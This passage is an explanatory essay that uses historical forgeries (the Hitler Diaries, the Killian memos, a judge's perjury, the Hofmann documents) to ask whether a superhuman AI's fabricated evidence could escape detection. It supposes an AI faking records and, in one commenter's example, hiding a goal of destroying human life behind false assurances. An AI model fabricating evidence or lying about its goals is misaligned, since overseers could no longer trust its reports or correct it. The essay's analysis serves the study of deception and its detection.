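# Would the inconsistencies that exposed past forgeries also expose a superhuman AI's fabrications?

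## What does it mean for a fabrication to be consistent?

A fabrication is false evidence that someone makes to pass off as true, such as a forged letter, a doctored photograph, an invented alibi or a database entry for a payment that nobody made. Investigators often expose fabrications by finding details that do not fit. Such details exposed the Hitler Diaries, which the German magazine *Stern* published in 1983 as Hitler's own journals, and the Killian documents, memos about George W. Bush's military service that the American broadcaster CBS presented in 2004. The people who made those forgeries had gaps in their knowledge and care. An AI system that knew more and planned better would presumably leave fewer inconsistencies, but it is much less clear whether it would leave none that matter.

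Even a small lie has this difficulty. Suppose a man tells his wife that he spent Tuesday night in Leeds on business, when he was actually across town. His claim can be checked against a train ticket, a hotel bill, a card statement and the phone company's log of which masts his phone used. It can also be checked with the colleague who sat beside his desk on Wednesday morning, the client he supposedly met and the boss who supposedly sent him. He may have thought about the hotel bill, but he probably hasn't thought about the colleague.

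The *fabricator* is whoever makes the false evidence, whether a person, an organisation or an AI. A *channel* is any route by which evidence reaches the person deciding what to believe, such as the hotel bill or the colleague. *Ground truth* is what is physically the case, regardless of the records, which here is that the man was across town. A *consistency check* is a comparison of one piece of evidence with another, or with known facts, that could reveal a contradiction, such as a phone call to the boss. An *anachronism* is a material, word, typeface or fact that did not yet exist at the claimed date, such as a hotel logo adopted a year after the date on the bill.

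A fabricated story can be perfectly consistent with itself, as novels often are, and still fail. The hard part is making it agree with things the fabricator did not make.

### Why true records agree without effort

If the man had gone to Leeds, the journey would have produced the ticket, the card payment and the phone log, and they would agree because one event caused them all. The liar has to work out separately how each record should match the others, and then make it match.

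Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the risks of AI, describes the link between an event and its traces as "entanglement". In Yudkowsky's essay *What is Evidence?*, something counts as evidence about a question only if it would have come out differently had the answer been different. A machine that beeps for winning lottery numbers is useless if it also beeps for losing ones. The technical version is that the evidence *E* and the target *T* must share what information theorists call mutual information:

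I(E; T) = Σ p(e, t) log₂ [ p(e, t) / (p(e) p(t)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of evidence and target, and it equals zero when the two are statistically independent. If the wife thinks her husband is equally likely to have gone or not, a phone log that always records the right city provides one bit of information, which is enough to tell her whether he went. His own answer provides zero bits if he would have said "Leeds" either way.

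A related principle in philosophy is that people should explain matching events by a common cause rather than coincidence. Elliott Sober's *Common Cause Explanation* (online 2022) traces this idea through Bertrand Russell, Hans Reichenbach and Wesley Salmon. The principle has exceptions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, there is no agreement about when it holds. A more important problem for forgery is that the fabricator is also a common cause. A forged ticket and a forged hotel bill match because the same person made both. Agreement between records therefore suggests that they share a cause but doesn't identify it. However, a real journey leaves marks on things that nobody thinks about, while a fabricator marks only things they think of and can reach.

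In *The Testimony of the Evangelists* (1846), Simon Greenleaf, a Harvard professor and authority on the law of evidence, argued that every real event is connected to a great many surrounding circumstances and is consistent with all of them. It is therefore "not possible for the wit of man to invent a story" that close comparison with the actual events of the time and place might not expose. He added that each extra witness or circumstance multiplies the places where statements can conflict with each other as well as with the truth. Five false statements form ten pairs that an examiner can compare without any outside record, and ten statements form forty-five.

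Greenleaf's argument supports the reliability of the Gospels less well than he thought. He relied on how well their incidental details fit what historians know of Roman Judea, but a historical novelist can get the governor, the taxes and the street names right and still invent the hero. Fit with background facts shows that the writer knew the background. An earlier defender of the New Testament, the English clergyman William Paley, tried to answer this worry with agreements too small and roundabout for anyone to have planned. In his chapter *Undesigned Coincidences*, he treats the obscurity of the matches between Paul's letters and the Acts of the Apostles as the sign that nobody contrived them. That inference depends on an estimate of how much trouble a forger would take, and the estimate changes if the forger is an AI that can contrive such matches with little effort.

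Greenleaf also observed that false witnesses adapt by speaking in generalities, and that where they must give names and particulars, they choose ones "out of the reach of all opposing proof". They tend to speak fluently about the main matter, which they have prepared, but give little detail about everything around it. On this account, detail is a sign of honesty only where someone could easily refute it if it were false.

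### The pebble and the geologist

The best-known modern statement of the argument is Yudkowsky's *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008). He argues that a pebble's crystals and mix of elements carry information about the planet where it formed, though not enough to determine the Earth's countries and politics, since other planets could produce the same pebble. If he falsely told a geologist that the pebble came from the beach at Half Moon Bay, in California, the geologist might recognize the lie at once because it is the wrong kind of rock or because the sea has not worn it enough. Yudkowsky says he does not know enough about pebbles to guess what would give him away, and his point is that liars cannot protect themselves against links they have never heard of.

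The same thing happens in conversation. In Yudkowsky's example, somebody claims to have been on a business trip and, when asked what it was about, says the negotiations are confidential. The listener, delighted by this sign of trust, offers to call the boss to say thanks, so the liar now has to say the boss is out of the office. Yudkowsky calls lies contagious because each answer protects the last one but creates a new claim that somebody could check.

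His argument concerns only the links that an observer could actually notice, which form a much sparser network than the network of all physical influences. By his figure, a penny on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, but noise swamps this influence, so no astronomer could study the Moon and learn whether the penny landed heads or tails.

A geologist replied to Yudkowsky's pebble example that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so an expert could tell a mountain pebble from a beach pebble but not a driveway pebble from a beach one. Yudkowsky reported the correction in a follow-up essay, *Dark Side Epistemology*, as a further illustration of how little he knew about pebbles. It also means that if someone had picked up a pebble from the driveway and claimed to have found it on the beach, an expert could not have caught the lie by examining the pebble.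 Someone who doesn't know how the facts are linked can therefore overestimate the risk of a lie as well as underestimate it.

Yudkowsky concedes, "Not all lies are uncovered, not all liars are punished," and concludes only that nobody short of a god can tell a perfect lie *without risk*. Commenters under the essay distinguished between lies that someone could detect and lies that someone does detect. One argued that many lies survive because people "simply don't care", rarely try to sort true from false, and do it badly when they try. Another replied that liars now leave digital trails, which technology twenty years later would join into something like a universal rewind button. Neither offered data, but the first objection identifies something the argument from linked facts leaves out, which is that somebody has to compare two records before a contradiction between them can expose a lie.

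A philosophical dispute about the past has much the same structure. David Lewis held that later events usually overdetermine earlier ones, meaning roughly that an event leaves many more traces than are needed to establish that it happened. *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) replies that investigators may still be unable to tell what happened, because traces can exist without being of any use to them.

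### Limits of skill, knowledge and access

Three obstacles can make a fabrication fail, and greater intelligence does not affect them equally. To judge whether a more capable fabricator would escape exposure, we therefore need to know why a particular fabrication failed.

A *limit of skill* is an obstacle that more care, knowledge or computation would remove. For example, a forger might date a letter 1935 but type it in a typeface designed in 1960. The history of typefaces is published, so the forger could have avoided the anachronism by looking it up.

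A fabricator faces a *limit of knowledge* when he has not observed some fact and cannot infer it. The man who was never in Leeds says that he ate dinner in the hotel restaurant, but a burst pipe had closed it that evening. Only the staff and the guests know about the closure, and he could not discover it by thinking for longer.

A *limit of access* exists when the fabricator cannot alter some object or record, even if he knows what it shows. The husband may know that the phone company has logged his phone across town, but he cannot change the log because it is stored on the company's computers.

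Where these limits fall depends on the fabricator. A better reasoner with more data may be able to infer a fact that a person could not, in which case the obstacle was one of skill. Access depends on which systems a fabricator can write to, and an AI that runs a company's records department has more of it than a husband hiding something from his wife. The limits also interact. A record that can't be altered only threatens a story that contradicts it, so a limit of access matters most when the fabricator doesn't know what the record contains or has already committed to a version that it contradicts.

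Something like the second happened to Marcus Einfeld, a retired judge of the Federal Court of Australia. In January 2006 a speed camera in Sydney caught his Lexus at 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The fine was A$77. Einfeld swore that he had been out of town and had lent the car to an American friend, Professor Teresa Brennan. Brennan had died three years earlier. A newspaper editor appears to have noticed this first, although The Jewish Chronicle's *The lawyer, the lies and the fast ladies* credits the police. Einfeld then produced a 20-page statement, described in the Irish Examiner's *Former judge jailed after lying to avoid $70 fine*, giving elaborate details of another version in which he was still not the driver. This time he said the borrower was a second woman with the same name.

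Each new version of Einfeld's story conflicted with evidence he could not change. Mobile phone records placed him near the camera that day, having lunch at a restaurant. He said he had been driving his mother's Corolla, but security footage showed it parked outside her apartment block all day, as The Jewish Chronicle reported. He had also claimed to be in Forster, up the coast, that weekend, but a fellow diner, a Mr Mangos, remembered chatting with him about hotels. According to a court report reposted as *nsw mangos says he chatted to einfeld* (2012), Mangos could place the conversation between 3.30 and 3.56 pm because the restaurant closed his table at 3.56. Einfeld pleaded guilty to perjury and perverting the course of justice, and served two years in prison.

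The phone records and the footage are clear limits of access. The dead professor is harder to classify. Prosecutors alleged that Einfeld knew she had died, as The Independent reported from the committal hearing. Whether or not he knew, a death is easy to look up, so I count naming her as an error of skill. Einfeld was a former barrister and judge, which suggests that professional familiarity with evidence is not enough to make someone good at inventing it. But one case can't show how often lies of this kind fail, because newspapers don't report on the drivers who get away with them. Yudkowsky, who uses the case as a real-life example in *Of Lies and Black Swan Blowups*, admits to "obvious selective reporting".

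### What "superhuman" means here

Yudkowsky sums up his argument in a mock proverb: "Only God can tell a truly plausible lie." By that standard, such a lie would require omniscience. A superhuman AI would fall short of that but be more capable than Einfeld, since "superhuman" here means better than the best human experts at inference, writing and planning, but not all-knowing or able to act everywhere. Such a system could check every typeface against its date and remember everything it had told everyone. It would still not have been in the hotel in Leeds, and it could not edit a paper ledger in a locked drawer unless it got someone or something to open the drawer.

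Yudkowsky's 2008 essay also imagines a superintelligence, but one that detects lies. He argues that if it scanned the whole Earth, it would find at least every lie that some brain still holds evidence of. Greater intelligence can therefore help the checker as well as the fabricator. The hard case is a fabricator much more intelligent than the people checking its claims.

### Never found out, or believed for long enough

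Einfeld's lie worked at first. The Local Court accepted his account at the hearing and dismissed the charge, according to the motoring site TheNewspaper in *Australia*.

A fabricator may therefore aim never to be found out, or only to be believed until somebody makes a decision, after which exposure may do the fabricator little harm. One of Yudkowsky's commenters objected that the risk of eventual discovery deters only those who value an unblemished reputation above a short-term gain, and that fooling some of the people some of the time might be enough for an unscrupulous agent.

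Deceiving people until they make a decision is much easier than deceiving them for ever. Suppose each check independently has a 5 per cent chance of exposing a fabrication. The fabrication would survive five checks before the decision about 77 per cent of the time, but would survive a hundred only about 0.6 per cent of the time. A lasting deception must also withstand methods that nobody has invented yet, as criminals learned when DNA testing was applied to old evidence. A fabrication may therefore last long enough to influence a decision even if it would eventually be exposed. Later exposure helps more when the decision can be reversed, as when a court could return to Einfeld's speeding fine, than when it can't, as with a missile launch.

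Some lies have very few links to facts outside the liar. Another commenter imagined an AI that changes its own goals and falsely assures people that it has not adopted one that involves destroying human life. The commenter thought linked facts would not expose this lie until the AI was actively pursuing the goal, so catching it earlier would take a lie detector or the ability to read the agent's source code. Unlike a false claim about a business trip, which conflicts with tickets and phone logs from the first day, a false claim about a goal that an AI has not yet acted on may conflict with nothing outside the AI. By the time it does, people may already have decided to trust the system.

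## How were the Hitler Diaries and the Killian documents exposed?

Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia from Stuttgart, wrote the Hitler Diaries between 1981 and 1983. He filled sixty school notebooks, which he stained with tea and ink from an ordinary artists' shop. Gerd Heidemann, a reporter at *Stern*, bought them for about 9.3 million marks of the magazine's money. Kujau based his story on a real plane crash near the village of Börnersdorf in April 1945. He said that the plane had been carrying Hitler's papers, that local people had hidden the diaries, and that his brother, an East German general, was now smuggling them out.

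Two detailed accounts describe how the Hitler Diaries were exposed. *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries* is by Josef Henke, who looked after Nazi party records at the West German Federal Archives and examined the diaries himself. *Selling Hitler*, by the journalist Robert Harris, draws on interviews, trial evidence and *Stern*'s internal inquiry, and has much more about what went on inside the magazine. The two accounts disagree on a few points, one of them important.

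### The handwriting reports of 1982

*Stern* wanted experts to approve the diaries but also wanted to keep them secret. In April 1982 its staff cut one page from a volume about Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, who flew to Scotland in 1941. They sent the page out for testing with some loose "Hitler" papers that Kujau had also forged, and didn't tell the examiners that any diaries existed.

One examiner was Ordway Hilton, a retired New York police specialist who could not read German. Handwriting examiners test a questioned item against a *comparison set* of items accepted as genuine. Three of the seven items in Hilton's set were photocopies of real Hitler documents from the Federal Archives. The other four were originals from Heidemann's private collection, a note promoting a general and three signed photographs, and Kujau had forged all of them. On 11 May Hilton reported that the same person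 had written everything. He was right about much of it, because Kujau had also forged the questioned papers.

The comparison set itself contained a clue. Under the microscope, Hilton saw that the cross-stroke of the "A" in "Adolf" slanted downward in the archive's photocopies but was level in Heidemann's originals. He made little of it, because signatures change and the originals bore dates at least four years later than the photocopies. Max Frei-Sulzer, a former head of the Zurich police forensic department, received the same four forgeries among his comparison samples. In June he declared that there could be "no doubt" that Hitler had written the papers.

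Nobody seems to have planned this. According to *Stern*'s inquiry, as Harris reports it, two of Heidemann's colleagues asked him for extra samples and failed to keep them apart from the archive's. But Kujau had been selling to a small circle of collectors for years, so his work was likely to turn up wherever someone looked for handwriting to compare against. DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries* (2023) recounts that the businessman Fritz Stiefel, whose supplier was Kujau, had earlier checked the first diary against other Hitler manuscripts he owned and found that it matched.

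Contamination does not explain the third report, because the five comparison documents given to Huebner, a police examiner in Rhineland-Palatinate, were all genuine and came from the Federal Archives. On 25 May he judged three of the papers genuine "with a probability bordering on certainty", and thought the Hess page, which he had seen only as a photocopy, was very probably Hitler's. Harris attributes the error partly to haste and a small sample. In *Hitler's Handwriting*, Hensher (2012) takes the whole episode as a sign that forensic handwriting analysis is much less accurate than its practitioners say.

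That may be right, but the writing did contain errors that an examiner could find. In May 1983 the American dealer Kenneth Rendell brought about a hundred samples of authentic Hitler writing to *Stern*'s New York office. In about a day, he photocopied 22 pages of the 1932 diary, cut out the capital letters and pasted them beside capitals from the genuine samples. The E, H and K were plainly different. Rendell had more text than Huebner, and he had an advantage over all the 1982 examiners because much of the world's press was already calling the diaries fakes.

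### The warning of 28 March 1983

Henke did not think handwriting alone was enough, and in July 1982 the Federal Archives sent nine of the *Stern* papers to the federal police laboratory for tests on the paper and ink. The laboratory was busy with terrorism cases, and its expert, Louis Werner, did not give his first findings until 28 March 1983, with Heidemann in the room.

The two accounts differ on what Werner said. Henke remembers him saying cautiously that at least one sheet might contain whiteners unknown in Hitler's lifetime, which he wanted to check with a paper chemist at Bayer. According to Harris, Werner said that at least six of the nine were forgeries. In Harris's account, six glowed under ultraviolet light, as paper containing a modern whitening agent does, one carried recent glue, and one of the letters was typed on a typewriter built after 1956. In both accounts, a police chemist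 had warned *Stern* almost four weeks before it announced the diaries.

If Harris's list is correct, the glowing items included the three signed photographs, which Hilton and Frei-Sulzer had used as standards, so Werner's result undermined two of the three handwriting reports as well as the papers themselves. Heidemann and Thomas Walde, the head of *Stern*'s history department, instead took the three handwriting reports as proof that the papers were real. They thought that whitener might have rubbed off on the papers in transit, that Werner might have made a mistake, or that a few bad items might have got in among the good ones. Heidemann consulted Kujau, who assured him that whitener had been in use since 1915.

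The only page from the actual diaries was among the three that Werner had not yet rejected. He needed another week and permission to cut a piece from it. Walde told Heidemann to collect the papers and come home, and neither man mentioned the matter to the magazine's editors or managers. In mid-April Walde sent three more sheets for testing, through the Federal Archives, to a chemist named Arnold Rentz. *Stern* announced the diaries on 22 April, the day Rentz's results were due. It had shown the material to Rupert Murdoch's company and to *Newsweek*, and after the sales talks collapsed it feared that *Newsweek* would print the story first.

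Two historians had inspected the books by then. Hugh Trevor-Roper, who had written a famous account of Hitler's last days, read a summary on the plane to Zurich on 8 April and thought it was rubbish. In it, Hitler approved Hess's flight in advance, but Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, had told Trevor-Roper that Hitler howled when he heard the news. Then Trevor-Roper saw 58 volumes on a table in a bank and wondered why anyone would forge sixty when six would do. *Stern*'s representatives also told him, falsely, that chemical tests had confirmed the age of the paper. Gerhard Weinberg, an American historian of Nazi foreign policy, came four days later and thought that nobody in his right mind would risk forging hundreds of signatures. Both men were estimating how much trouble a forger would take, as Paley had done with the letters of Paul. They guessed too low for Kujau,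 who wrote Hitler's hand quickly and was paid by the volume.

For a much better check, Weinberg had also brought a copy of the daily notes kept by Hitler's valet, Heinz Linge, for the second half of 1943. The notes were unpublished and held in the National Archives in Washington, so a forger was unlikely to have seen them. But Kujau's entries for late 1943 contained so little that Weinberg could not make a proper comparison. Greenleaf had noticed that false witnesses likewise speak in generalities where somebody might contradict them.

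### What the archivists found in the text

*Stern* presented the diaries on 25 April to 27 television crews and more than 200 journalists. Henke attended mainly to make sure nobody thought the Federal Archives had endorsed the diaries. He left with three volumes he had chosen himself. From 30 April, he and his colleague Klaus Oldenhage read the volumes separately so that neither would influence the other.

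They were suspicious almost immediately. Hitler disliked writing, yet the diarist had written in the same even handwriting for over a decade and never corrected a word. That alone did not prove forgery, so they looked for factual errors. Henke gives four examples.

The diary's entry for 19 January 1934 mentions a law that the government never issued. Harris describes what is probably the same entry and explains it as a law of 19 January 1933 entered under the wrong year.

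In the forged entry for 9 January 1934, Hitler claims to have talked to President Hindenburg to stop him from sparing Marinus van der Lubbe, the Dutchman condemned for burning down the Reichstag. Henke could show from the files of the Reich Chancellery that Hindenburg had already turned down the Dutch plea for mercy on 6 January, so the conversation would have been pointless.

The diary entry for 22 June 1934 calls Franz Gürtner "Reich and Prussian Minister of Justice". Gürtner was only Reich minister at the time. The longer title did not come into official use until 16 October, so the title is an anachronism of less than four months.

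The error Henke found most striking concerns a telegram of August 1937, in which Hitler congratulated General Franz Ritter von Epp on the fiftieth anniversary of joining the army. The diary reverses the roles and has von Epp congratulating Hitler, which is impossible because Hitler was only 48.

After four more volumes arrived from Switzerland, the archivists traced most of Kujau's material to the Nazi party newspaper, the *Völkischer Beobachter*, and to a collection of Hitler's speeches and proclamations that Max Domarus had published in 1962. Hans Booms, the president of the Federal Archives, noticed that when Domarus had nothing for a particular day, the diaries had no entry for it either. The diaries also repeated Domarus's mistakes. According to Time's *Hitler's Forged Diaries*, both put the crowd at a rally in Breslau at half a million, while more reliable reports had estimated 130,000.

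A shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared fact. Hitler and Domarus could both be right about the date of a speech because the speech took place on that date, but they are very unlikely to have independently given the same wrong crowd figure. A copied mistake also helps date the text, since a diary that copies errors from a 1962 book must have been written after the book. A later section explains how shared errors reveal a shared source.

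Sources disagree on whether the von Epp telegram is one of these copied mistakes. Henke writes that Domarus quoted it correctly and that Kujau swapped the sender and recipient. Harris and Time both report that the mistake was already in Domarus. Henke had the books in front of him, but Harris's version comes with an account by Booms, who was Henke's superior. Checking Domarus under 16 August 1937 would settle the question. The diary entry is impossible either way. If Henke is right, Kujau read Domarus carelessly; if Harris and Time are right, he copied the mistake, which is one more trace of the book he used.

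### What the laboratories found in the books

The government announced on 6 May that the diaries were forgeries. By then the laboratories had examined three volumes, which were dated 1934, 1941 and 1943 according to *The Pursuit of Fakery* (Shell, 1983). The paper contained a whitener that manufacturers did not start using until about 1955. The binding and the red threads attached to the seals contained polyester, which also came after the war.

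Evidence of this kind depends on knowing when a material first became available, and *Stern* disputed those dates in the last days of its defence of the diaries. Its publisher searched chemistry books and found a pre-war substance with a promising name. A contact at Bayer thought the whitener might have been in experimental use in the 1930s. The defence was not absurd, since one of the fibres in the bindings, a type of nylon, went back to 1938. It was in bulk production by 1943, so it proved little about the latest of the three volumes, but the polyester could not be explained in this way.

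The labels on the covers were typed on a machine from the right period, an Adler model made between 1925 and 1934. But type wears down with use, and Time reported that the label for 1943 showed no more wear than the one for 1934, so someone had typed nine years' worth of labels in quick succession. Harris gives the gap as seven years because he compares the 1934 label with the one on the Hess volume of 1941.

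The ink gave the most direct result, because testing it did not depend on knowing when any material was invented. Chemists measured how much chloride had evaporated from the ink and concluded that Kujau had written the Hess volume within the previous two years and the 1943 volume within the previous twelve months. Antonio Cantu, an ink specialist at the FBI, told Shell that the diaries would have failed even if Kujau had used old paper and old ink, because ions in ink spread slowly through the paper after writing and had not spread far enough. By the same account, that method could help date only documents up to about ten years old.

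Meanwhile, reporters had been checking the plane crash at Börnersdorf. *Der Spiegel*, a rival magazine, found the SS man who had discovered the wreck. He remembered gold bars, pistols and ammunition, but no papers. The *Sunday Times*, which had bought the British rights and badly wanted the diaries to be real, found a quarryman who had been thirteen at the time and recalled a survivor clutching a wooden case. Kujau could not control what either man said, but what the reporters learned depended a good deal on what they hoped to find.

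### The Killian documents

On 8 September 2004 the CBS programme *60 Minutes Wednesday* showed four memos apparently written in the early 1970s by Lieutenant Colonel Jerry Killian, who had commanded George W. Bush in the Texas Air National Guard and had since died. Critics soon objected that the memos looked as if they had been typed on a modern word processor, citing, among other things, a small raised "th" after a number. CBS replied on 10 September by showing an undisputed Guard record from 1968 that also had a small "th".

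Peter Tytell, a New York document examiner whose family had run a typewriter repair shop, was watching. He says it took him five seconds to see that the 1968 record came from an Olympia manual typewriter and that its "th" didn't match the one in the memo. The Olympia's "th" was underlined and level with the number, while the memo's rose well above the number and was not underlined. CBS later commissioned a review by Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, and Louis Boccardi, a former head of the Associated Press. An appendix to their report, *Panel Observations Peter Tytell's Analysis of Typestyle Issues*, describes how Tytell went through the machines that might have produced the memos.

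Tytell first noticed that the memos had proportional spacing, in which an "m" takes more room than an "i". Most office typewriters of the period gave every letter the same width, so this ruled out the large majority of machines, including the Olympia manual. The letters also had serifs, the small feet at the ends of strokes, which ruled out more. He then searched a standard atlas of typewriter faces and found no match among the proportional serif designs. He also compared the memos with the 18 proportional faces available for IBM's Selectric office machines and rejected those faces on details such as the capital M and W and the figure 5.

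This left the IBM Selectric Composer, which some of Tytell's colleagues had publicly suggested. It was an expensive machine used mostly by printers. Its closest typeface, Press Roman, resembled the memos but had a much narrower M and W, a wider opening in the G and a longer, steeper slash. None of the Composer's typefaces had a raised "th" as standard. An office could have had one welded on, but Tytell thought a Guard office was unlikely to own a Composer. The memos' letters did match Times New Roman as Microsoft Word prints it.

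Times New Roman existed in 1972, but it was an anachronism on an office memo. Its designers produced it for *The Times* of London in 1931, and it went on sale in 1933. According to Tytell, only typesetting equipment and similar large machines offered it until desktop publishing arrived in the 1980s.

Tytell argued by elimination, so his conclusion depended on whether he had considered every possible typestyle. The panel found his reasoning "credible and persuasive", but said in a footnote that it was not certain he had accounted for every typestyle available at the time. Tytell conceded that the memos had deteriorated so much through copying and downloading that comparing letter shapes was partly subjective.

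Another test avoids the shapes altogether. Phinney (2020), in *Detecting Backdated Documents Through Line Layout Approaches to Font Identification*, traces the idea to an Adobe employee who was looking at the Bush memos in 2004. In a proportional font, the length of a line is the sum of the widths of its characters:

L = s × Σ n(c) w(c)

Here n(c) is the number of times the character c occurs in the line, w(c) is its width in the font, and s is the scale of the copy. "Illicit" and "mammoth" both have seven letters, so they are equally long on an ordinary typewriter, but in Times New Roman "mammoth" is nearly twice as long. So if the right-hand margin is ragged, where each line ends depends on the font. A photocopier may blur the letters and shrink the page, but shrinking changes s equally for every line, so the pattern of longer and shorter lines stays the same. An examiner can retype the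 text in a candidate font and see whether the lines end in the same relative positions.

According to Phinney, a large enough sample of lines identifies a font almost like a fingerprint. But people have tried the method on only a few fonts at a time, and nobody has measured its error rate across thousands. Some fonts deliberately copy the spacing of older ones. Phinney also warns that a font can be in use before its official release. Outside testers had Microsoft's Calibri for almost two years before its release, so a document in Calibri from that period might be genuine. *Stern* had similarly hoped that the whitener in the diaries' paper was in use earlier than believed.

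CBS had only copies of the memos, so no one could test the ink or paper or find a physical clue like the diaries' polyester thread, and more depended on *provenance*, the documented history of where an item came from and who has held it. Another appendix to the panel's report, *Background on Document Authentication*, lists the usual ways to establish that a document is genuine: ask the author, ask someone else who saw its creation, or trace an unbroken chain of custody from the original file. CBS had done none of these before the broadcast and was relying on document examiners. On 11 September, Tytell sent the programme one of his charts. The retired Guard officer who supplied the memos later admitted misleading CBS about where he had got them, and on 20 September the network said that it could not prove they were authentic.

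People also disputed what the memos said. One, dated August 1973, described General Staudt applying pressure on Bush's behalf, although Staudt had retired the year before. Defenders answered that a retired general could still apply pressure. Killian's former secretary, Marian Carr Knox, said that she had not typed the memos but that they reflected what Killian thought at the time. If she was right, someone forged documents to support a story that was at least partly true. The panel's appendix likewise defines a document as authentic if it is what it is claimed to be, whether or not its contents are accurate.

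Kujau's story of the smuggling general had protected the diaries from the same question about custody. Heidemann refused to name his source, saying lives were at stake, and *Stern* accepted this until the night after the government's announcement. Phillip Knightley, a *Sunday Times* reporter, remembered his paper's purchase of forged Mussolini diaries in 1968. Two days before the launch, he wrote to his editor that "secrecy and speed work for the con man", but the letter made no difference.

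### Which errors could a better forger have avoided?

A more skilled forger could have avoided most of these errors. He could have used old paper, looked up Gürtner's title in the official record, and caught the mistake in the von Epp telegram with simple arithmetic. Kujau had no academic training and wrote his entries hastily, and a human forger could do much better. Other forgers' work has passed laboratory tests, as the next section describes.

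The diaries' lack of content would have been harder to fix. Henke thought the handwriting was close to a masterpiece, but he was also struck by how little the books contained. Entries about new laws gave the date and the contents, as a newspaper would, but not the arguments that led to them. Secret decisions that historians had since found in the archives were missing because they were not in Domarus. Better penmanship would not have helped Kujau, who had no way of knowing what Hitler said to his ministers in private. A forger who patiently read the archives could have added the secrets that historians already knew, but he would have had to guess at any others.

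Kujau did sometimes guess or invent. Much of what he made up was private trivia that no one could check, such as Hitler's flatulence and Eva Braun's complaints about his breath. The Hess story was a more substantial invention, and Trevor-Roper saw through it before his plane landed. Other inventions had little to do with ignorance. The entry for 20 January 1942, the day Nazi officials met at the Wannsee Conference to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, has Hitler hoping to find the Jews somewhere to live in the East. When historians finally read the full text some forty years later, they found Holocaust denial built into it, according to the House of the Wannsee Conference's *Kujau's Hitler and the Wannsee Conference*.

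By Henke's account, the diaries' emptiness made the archivists suspicious but did not prove forgery, since a genuine diary can also be dull. For proof they needed actual errors, and Kujau could have avoided nearly all the ones they found. His ignorance of what Hitler said and did in private left gaps rather than contradictions, and in Weinberg's case those gaps protected Kujau.

The table sorts the errors by the kind of limit behind them. A few depend on what one assumes about the forger.

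| Error | What it conflicted with | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Hitler Diaries** | | |
| Whitener in the paper | Date the whitener came into use | Skill |
| Polyester in binding and threads | Date polyester came into use | Skill |
| Labels for 1934 and 1943 with equal wear | Normal wear on a typewriter | Skill |
| Ink one or two years old | Rate at which ink changes on paper | Skill if treatment can imitate age; otherwise access, since nobody can write on a page in 1943 |
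| Capitals E, H and K | Genuine Hitler handwriting | Skill |
| Law under the wrong date | Published laws | Skill |
| Talk with Hindenburg about van der Lubbe | Reich Chancellery files | Knowledge for a forger using only printed books; skill for one who can read the files |
| Gürtner's title | Official usage before October 1934 | Skill |
| Von Epp telegram reversed | Hitler's age | Skill |
| Mistakes shared with Domarus | More reliable reports | Skill |
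| Hitler's approval of Hess's flight | Accounts by people who were there | Skill, since some were in print |
| Almost nothing that was not already in print | What a dictator would know | Knowledge |
| Papers from the Börnersdorf crash | Memory of the man who found the wreck | Access |
| **Killian documents** | | |
| Times New Roman, proportional spacing and raised "th" | Office typewriters of the early 1970s | Skill |
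| Pressure from a retired general | Date of his retirement | Skill, if it was an error |
| No original and no chain of custody | Guard files and the people who kept them | Access |

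## Which forgeries passed expert tests, and what exposed them?

Historians can list Kujau's mistakes because archivists and chemists caught him. Every other forgery available for study was also exposed. Forgeries that nobody has doubted remain in archives under the names of their supposed authors and are missing from the sample, so the crudeness of the known forgeries is a poor guide to the quality of the best ones.

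### How many does nobody catch?

None of the commonly quoted figures for how much art is fake comes from a sound sample. The Fine Art Expert Institute, a Geneva laboratory, put it at half the works on the market, but Artnet News' *50 Percent Art Forgery Estimate May Be Exaggerated… Duh* points out that owners mostly send the laboratory works they already suspect. Another common figure, 40 per cent, comes from Thomas Hoving, a former director of the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The Daily Beast's *Are Over Half the Works on the Art Market Really Fakes?* says he meant the works he had evaluated for the museum, but Center for Art Law's *Bring Me the Head of King David* gives it as his figure for the whole market. The usual figure for museums is 10 per cent, which Salon's *The secret lives of works of art* (2017) rejects, arguing that museums have acquired very few deliberate forgeries. Bort and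 Metzgar's *Art valuers must be diligent given risk of forgeries* (2025) reports that some experts think nobody can work out the true number.

There is a much better estimate for company accounts. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. About a fifth of large American companies were Andersen clients, and they suddenly faced new auditors, suspicious investors and curious reporters. Suppose that a share *f* of companies had already committed fraud, whoever audited them. If ordinary scrutiny catches a fraction *d* of frauds and the heavier scrutiny catches *d′*, then

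revealed fraud among other firms / revealed fraud among Andersen clients = (f × d) / (f × d′) = d / d′

The unknown *f* cancels. Since *d′* can't exceed 1, the ratio is at least *d*, so it is an upper limit on the share of fraud that normally comes to light. Dyck and colleagues estimate the ratio at about one third, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 0.45. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier accounting studies support. It also counts allegations that companies settled out of court, so some of the "frauds" may not have been deliberate.

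The same method would work for forged letters, though we shouldn't apply the one-third figure to them. Investigators would pick a batch of documents for some reason other than how suspicious they look, then examine all of them thoroughly. Something close to this happened by accident in Salt Lake City in 1985.

### Mark Hofmann

Mark Hofmann dealt in historical documents, especially those of the Mormon Church. In 1985 he was selling what seemed to be the only surviving copy of the "Oath of a Freeman", a sheet printed in Massachusetts in 1639. It would have been the first known piece of printing from what is now the United States. The New York bookseller Justin Schiller was handling the sale and asked $1.5 million. Hofmann had tricked a New York bookshop into writing him a real receipt for the sheet.

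In late May the Library of Congress reported that its tests had found "no evidence that would contravene" a mid-17th-century date for the Oath, according to The Intelligent Collector. James Gilreath, a former rare-books specialist at the Library, later stressed that it had not said the Oath was genuine, in a passage quoted in Artdaily's *'The Oath of a Freeman,' one of America's most notorious forgeries*. According to Rare Book Hub, only one of the experts Schiller consulted thought it was a fake. Schiller discounted that opinion because the same scientist had authenticated the Shroud of Turin. The Library hesitated, reportedly over the price and the provenance. The American Antiquarian Society offered $250,000, but Schiller turned it down.

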